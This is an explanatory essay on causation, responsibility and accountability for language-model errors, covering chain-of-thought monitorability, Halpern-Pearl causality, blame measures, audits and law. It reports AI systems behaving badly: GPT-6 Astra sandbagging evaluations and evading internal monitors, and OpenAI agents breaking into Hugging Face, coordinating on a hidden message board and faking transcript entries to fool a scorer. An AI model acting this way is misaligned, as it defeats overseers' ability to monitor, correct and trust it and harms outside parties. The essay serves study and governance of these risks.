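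Scoring a causal property of the reasoning does not by itself avoid the problem. In *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for strong links between prompt, reasoning and answer, which they estimated from gradients. In the simplest version, the model learned to write longer and longer text until it reached the 2,048-token limit, because length inflated the estimates. They fixed this by shuffling the tokens to find the part of the signal that did not depend on meaning, then removing it. Unlike Fu and colleagues, they also rewarded a direct link from prompt to answer, so the two groups disagree about the ideal graph.

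OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning during reinforcement learning. In May 2026, it disclosed that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. In guidelines published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI recommended that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

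Hiding the reasoning from graders removes its direct effect on the grade, but the reasoning may still become less informative. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to keep incriminating statements out of its answers could also make them rarer in its reasoning.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's earlier findings were reassuring. In December 2025, the company reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to meaningfully reduce monitorability. In March 2026, it published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

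OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its alignment tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

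According to the overview, these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decline on OpenAI's standard evaluations, so the decline is not limited to cases where someone asks Astra to hide its reasoning.

None of this shows what caused Astra's results. OpenAI says it changed both the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning to improve Astra's alignment. Fortune (2026) also reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which can run the same layers several times before producing a token and so do more of its computation outside the written text. The experts Fortune interviewed mainly worried that other companies would take the design further, and did not necessarily blame it for Astra's results. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train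 models that differ in only one respect, such as the grading, and compare their monitorability across several random seeds.

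## From the cause of an output to accountability for it

Suppose the assistant's false answer about the Great Wall ends up in a school textbook. A developer pretrained the model on text that repeats the myth. A second company fine-tuned it on comparisons in which raters favoured agreement. A third company sold it to textbook authors as a fact-checking tool. One author told the assistant he was certain the Wall is visible from the Moon, the assistant agreed, and the publisher had to reprint the book.

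Asking who is at fault for a language model's error combines four questions. An actual cause is an event that brought about that particular error. The event's degree of responsibility measures how close it came to making the difference by itself. Blame also depends on what the people involved could have expected. Accountability is a duty to answer to someone for the error, and a company can have that duty even if it deserves no blame.

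### When an error has more causes than it needs

Let M, C and W be 1 if the myth was in the pretraining text, the comparisons favoured agreement, and the author's wording was confident. Suppose that, with the sampler's noise from that occasion, the assistant endorses the myth if at least two of the three are present:

E = 1 if M + C + W ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise.

(If nobody saved the noise, we would have only a probability, and the dispute over what a sampled model would have said would apply.)

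All three factors were present, and any two of them would have produced the error without the third. Under the usual test, a factor is a cause only if the error would not have happened without it. None of the three meets that test, even though the error plainly had causes.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause for such cases. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), by Halpern alone, compares three variants and proposes the simplest. Under this variant, a set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it passes three steps:

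1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. Some change to X would have prevented the outcome, possibly while we hold certain other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X passes the first two steps.

Changing M alone does not prevent the error. Changing both M and C does, because only W is left, so the pair is an actual cause. The other two pairs are actual causes for the same reason, so each factor is part of a cause.

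Holding other variables fixed is useful when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose the author would have consulted a website that repeated the same myth if the assistant had corrected him. The error would have appeared in the book either way. He never actually visited the website, though. If we hold that fact fixed and change the assistant's reply to a correction, the book is accurate, so the reply was an actual cause of the error.

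The two older variants also let us set other variables to values they did not have. If the comparisons had not favoured agreement, M would have decided whether the error occurred, so M is a cause by itself. These variants also require that M would still have produced the error in that imagined situation. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) reports that Halpern calls the two requirements the necessity condition and the sufficiency condition. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under the newest variant, and knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one.

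All three variants have trouble with omissions. The publisher's proofreader failed to correct the sentence, and so did every historian who never saw the manuscript. If any of them had corrected it, the book would have been accurate. Halpern concludes in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that there must be more to causality than structural equations, and adds a theory of defaults, which describes what normally happens. A proofreader normally reads the proofs, so of these omissions only hers was unusual.

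Ordinary judgements of cause depend on norms too. *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) describes an experiment about two gardeners whose employer told them which fertiliser to use. One used the wrong kind and the plants died. When asked about the effect of the fertiliser, nearly all participants instead attributed the deaths to the disobedient gardener. They did so more often if he had acted deliberately than if he had used the wrong kind by accident, although the fertiliser had the same effect on the plants in both cases.

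### How much responsibility each factor has

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no notion of cause into a number. Let k be the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on the factor in question. The factor's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

and a factor that is not a cause has degree 0. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the result is 6–5, each vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If it is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so the degree is 1/6.

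In the textbook case, one other factor must be removed before M is decisive, so k is 1 and M has degree 1/2, as do C and W. The three degrees add up to 1.5, so they are not shares of the publisher's bill. The fine-tuning company's bad comparisons also halve the developer's responsibility, which a court might dislike. If only the myth and the confident wording had been present, each would have had degree 1.

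Now suppose the company that sold the tool had switched off an automatic encyclopedia check that would have caught the error. The misprint then occurs only if at least two of the three factors are present and the check is off. Switching the check back on would have prevented the misprint with no other change, so the company's decision has a degree of responsibility of 1, while the other three factors remain at 1/2. An investigator who left the check out of the model would have missed the most responsible party.

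### What each party could have expected

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility across the situations that a person considered possible. Suppose the fine-tuning company thought there was an 80% chance that the pretraining text contained the myth and, independently, a 50% chance that a user would sound certain. The encyclopedia check is off in every case.

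| Other factors present | Probability | Responsibility of the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Myth and confident wording | 40% | 1/2 |
| Myth only | 40% | 1 |
| Confident wording only | 10% | 1 |
| Neither | 10% | 0 |

The company's degree of blame is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. This is higher than its actual responsibility of 1/2 because its comparisons would have been decisive in most situations where it expected an error.

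The author knew much less. Suppose he thought there was a 20% chance that the assistant had learned the myth and a 10% chance that it tended to agree with users. By the same calculation, his degree of blame is 0.27, although his wording and the company's comparisons are equally responsible for the error.

If the deployer had warned him that the tool tends to agree with whatever users say, he would have known that C was 1, and his blame would be 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 = 0.9. The warning would shift some blame from the companies to him, even though the tool would be no safer if he phrased the question the same way.

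Ignorance also lowers blame, which seems to reward a company for not testing its model. An investigator can avoid this by using the probabilities a careful company would have assigned after ordinary tests, though the causal model doesn't determine how much testing counts as ordinary. The measure also leaves out intentions and benefits. If the agreeable comparisons also made the assistant much better at other tasks, the company's degree of blame would still be 0.7.

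### Who has to answer to whom

Kacianka and colleagues treat causation as a precondition for accountability. They start from a definition that the political scientist Staffan Lindberg drew from the social sciences. Under this definition, an agent has to explain its decisions in some area to a principal, who has a right to demand the explanation and to punish the agent for failing to give one. The agent can be a technical system, but the principal must be a person or organisation that others can sue. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for applications built on language models, similarly treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. It distinguishes accountability from transparency, because a company can publish everything about a model without anyone being able to demand a correction.

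An accountability pattern is a small causal graph that investigators can look for in the graph of a real system. In Lindberg's pattern, an agent affects an outcome through a mediator, and the principal is outside the graph. In the example of the textbook, the deployer affects the misprint through the assistant, and the publisher could be the principal.

The other pattern comes from RACI, a scheme that companies use to divide up work. Somebody is responsible for carrying out a task, exactly one person is accountable for the decision, others are consulted beforehand, and others are informed afterwards. Here is one way to apply it:

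| Party | Contribution to the error | Role | Records that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Myth in the pretraining text | Consulted | What it told the deployer about the model's weaknesses |
| Fine-tuner | Comparisons that favoured agreement | Responsible | Comparisons, reward model and checkpoints |
| Deployer | Switched off the check | Accountable | The decision, its reasons and the system's settings |
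| Author | Confident wording | Informed | His prompt and any warning he saw |

We could not have worked out the third column from the equations, because a contract could instead make the developer accountable for every error without changing the causal graph.

Kacianka and colleagues come close to denying this in their analysis of a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber car. Uber's developers had disabled the car's collision avoidance, and the safety driver did not notice a pedestrian. Lindberg's pattern does not clearly show who is accountable, because both the driver and the developers affected the accident. They argue that Uber is unambiguously accountable under RACI, because changing the Uber variable would change everything downstream and prevent the crash. But the same reasoning would make a model's developer accountable for anything anyone does with the model. Uber's duty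 to answer for the crash came from its role as operator of the car.

They are more cautious elsewhere, describing causal modelling as highly subjective and acknowledging that they cannot verify whether a graph correctly represents a social concept. The advantage of a graph is that other people can see its assumptions and dispute them.

A graph can also help engineers decide what to log. In one of their examples, a pilot flies a drone in bad weather without the right permission, and the drone crashes. They conclude that the operator can measure the pilot's effect without recording the weather, because in their graph the weather affects the crash only through the pilot. If the weather can also bring down a drone directly, it is a confounder and the operator needs to record it. Engineers who leave an arrow out of the graph may therefore fail to collect evidence they need. For example, a deployer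 who did not save the system prompt, on the assumption that it had no effect on agreement, could not check that assumption after the misprint.

### Auditing before anything goes wrong

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, November 2023) calls for auditors to find the causes of harm in advance, whereas degrees of responsibility concern an event that has already happened. The framework traces a system's effects on the world back through its behaviour, capabilities, internal structure and training, to the decisions and institutions behind them. It proposes five kinds of audit, covering the system itself, security, deployment, training design and governance.

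They give particular attention to affordances, the resources and opportunities available to a system, such as internet access. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers may still get the right answer if it can open a calculator on the web. Giving it a browser changes what it can do without changing its parameters, so they recommend an audit before any change in affordances. They say guardrails also help determine affordances, so in the textbook case, the deployer's decision to switch off the encyclopedia check would need an audit, even if auditors had already approved the model.

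This causal framework has no equations, unlike a structural causal model. It can direct an auditor to the deployer's settings, but she would need an experiment to find out how much they affect the output.

Several of the same researchers soon asked what auditors should be allowed to see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending prompts and reading replies is not enough for a rigorous audit.

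### The evidence behind each claim

How much access an investigator needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrote this reply to this author | Prompt, system prompt, reply, model version and session record | Whether someone altered the record |
| His wording caused this reply | All of these, plus the parameters, the sampler's code and saved noise, and a way to rerun the system | Whether wording matters on other occasions |
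| Confident wording makes such replies more common | A way to run the same version many times | Whether the wording mattered on this occasion |
| Fine-tuning made the assistant more agreeable | Checkpoints from before and after | Which part of the fine-tuning did it |
| The comparisons made it more agreeable | Comparisons, reward model, training code and new training runs with several seeds | Whether other fine-tuning data would change the result |
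| The myth in the pretraining text contributed | The text, and models retrained without it | Whether small models, if used, behave like the large one |
| A company could have foreseen the error | Test results, warnings and messages between the companies | What a careful company would have known |

Even the first row can be difficult when many copies of a model are running. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance, roughly a single chat session, its own identifier. An investigator could use it to look up the deployer, the model version and any earlier incidents. If one instance starts others, linked identifiers would show which was the original. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that make payments or contact people, and warn of privacy risks. The identifiers also need protection against forgery. A digital signature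 would show who issued an identifier, and binding it to the system's output would make it harder for an attacker to attach someone else's identifier to a harmful instance.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether auditors can make up for limited access in other ways. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how many parameters it had. The auditors had three tasks:

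- Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. The number of queries and the auditor's size mattered more than access to the model.
- Detect a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Access was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most.
- Detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing one hidden layer was crucial, while further access added little. For kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on, more access sometimes made it worse.

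Goyal and colleagues conclude that the resources are partly interchangeable, so a company that refuses access to a model's internal parts might offer more queries or computing power instead. Two of the tasks used only small artificial classifiers, and every auditor learned from labelled examples that a real auditor might not have. The study's estimates are lower bounds, because a better-designed auditor might do more with the same resources.

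None of these tasks involves finding the cause of a particular output, and some of the evidence needed to find it cannot be replaced. No number of queries can make up for noise that the deployer discarded, or show whether the assistant's agreeableness came from pretraining or fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's parameters and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only prompt it did not.

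### What logs could show about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

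The investigators had far more evidence than most could expect. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from a message board. The agents had built the board inside a shared software repository, although they were supposed to work in isolation.

These records were good evidence of who did what. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR could name the agent that found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July, and the one that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers the next day. To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, although many transcripts had small parts missing.

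The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so some worked out how to fake entries. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool calls. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Every fake METR found was an obvious small test, but METR could not rule out more convincing ones.

The agents' actions affected the log directly, as well as the events it was supposed to record. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes signing a record of every automated decision and linking the records cryptographically, so that an auditor can detect any later edit. This would not solve the problem if an agent faked an entry before the system signed it, because the system would then preserve the false entry.

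The transcripts were also too long for three people to read. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, though about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR reports that the model made errors that took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

Claims about why the agents attacked are harder to support. METR infers from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but the experiments with biased hints showed that such reasoning can leave out causes. METR also thinks the evaluation contributed, because an estimated 30–40% of its tasks were impossible, and impossible tasks lead agents to look for ways to cheat. Rerunning the agents on solvable tasks would test this, but the researchers could not query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI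 had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack.

They could say even less about training. One researcher told them that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but the agreed scope did not cover how this behaviour arose during training. METR has called for fuller investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

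The terms of the investigation also fall short of Lindberg's definition of accountability, because METR had no right to demand an explanation and no power to impose a penalty. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says this hid nothing important except where the report notes it, and praises OpenAI for sharing so much.

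### How the choice of variables moves blame

Suppose any 10 of the 700 agents that took part could have carried out the attack, but no fewer. An agent would be decisive only if 690 of the others dropped out, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/691. A different model of the same attack could use a single variable for whether the agents shared a software repository. If separate repositories would have prevented the attack, which METR did not establish, the decision to share one has a degree of responsibility of 1.

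Both descriptions can be accurate. An investigator who used only the first would find hundreds of contributors, each with almost no responsibility. The agents were also mostly copies of one model, so treating them as independent voters would be misleading. Including a variable for that model's parameters would direct the investigator towards how it was trained instead.

Omitting a single arrow from a causal graph can matter as much. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated loan decisions in which an applicant's gender directly lowered the chance of approval. They measured the share of decisions that would change if gender changed but could affect the outcome only through routes the lender had declared unacceptable. The share was 43% with the correct graph and 1.2% when they left out the arrow from gender to approval, although the lender's decisions were the same.

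They would require the lender to publish its graph and its list of unacceptable routes before it uses the model. This would stop a company from choosing a convenient graph after a complaint, but the company could still commit to one at the start, so somebody else has to be able to challenge it. In the textbook case, the publisher could object that the deployer's graph omits the encyclopedia check, and rerun the system with the check on to show that it matters.

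### What the law requires

A developer would have to show the publisher few of the records in the evidence table. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A misprinted textbook would not have to be reported under this definition. The Hugging Face attack began inside an evaluation and did not trigger mandatory reporting either.

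The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, such as those that decide on credit. Their providers need technical documentation, a conformity assessment and human oversight. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Chaturvedi and colleagues give the superseded date of 2 August 2026. The Act also has a rule about telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues point out that people may still not know which system it is.

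Technical documentation would help with some of the claims in the evidence table, such as what a company knew about its model, but it cannot replace a record of the sampler's noise or a runnable checkpoint.

If the publisher sued, the court would apply its own idea of causation, which partly overlaps with Halpern and Pearl's. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The myth and the confident wording were together sufficient for the error, and neither was sufficient alone, so the myth counts as a cause under this test. Halpern gives conditions under which a version of the test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the two approaches further.

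Liability depends on more than causation, however. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, examine US law on defamation, wrongful death and speech that forms part of a crime. They report that ChatGPT 3.5 generated a false statement that a court had found Lemley liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written about trade secrets, and they suggest that the model had linked his name with the topic.

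Even if an experiment proved that explanation, a court would still have to consider who created the statement, whether a disclaimer matters, and whose state of mind counts when a program wrote the words. It would also have to decide whether to apply Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Henderson and colleagues find that the answer depends on technical details, such as whether a system only quotes existing text or composes its own. They oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability for AI companies, and want the law to encourage investment in specific safety measures.
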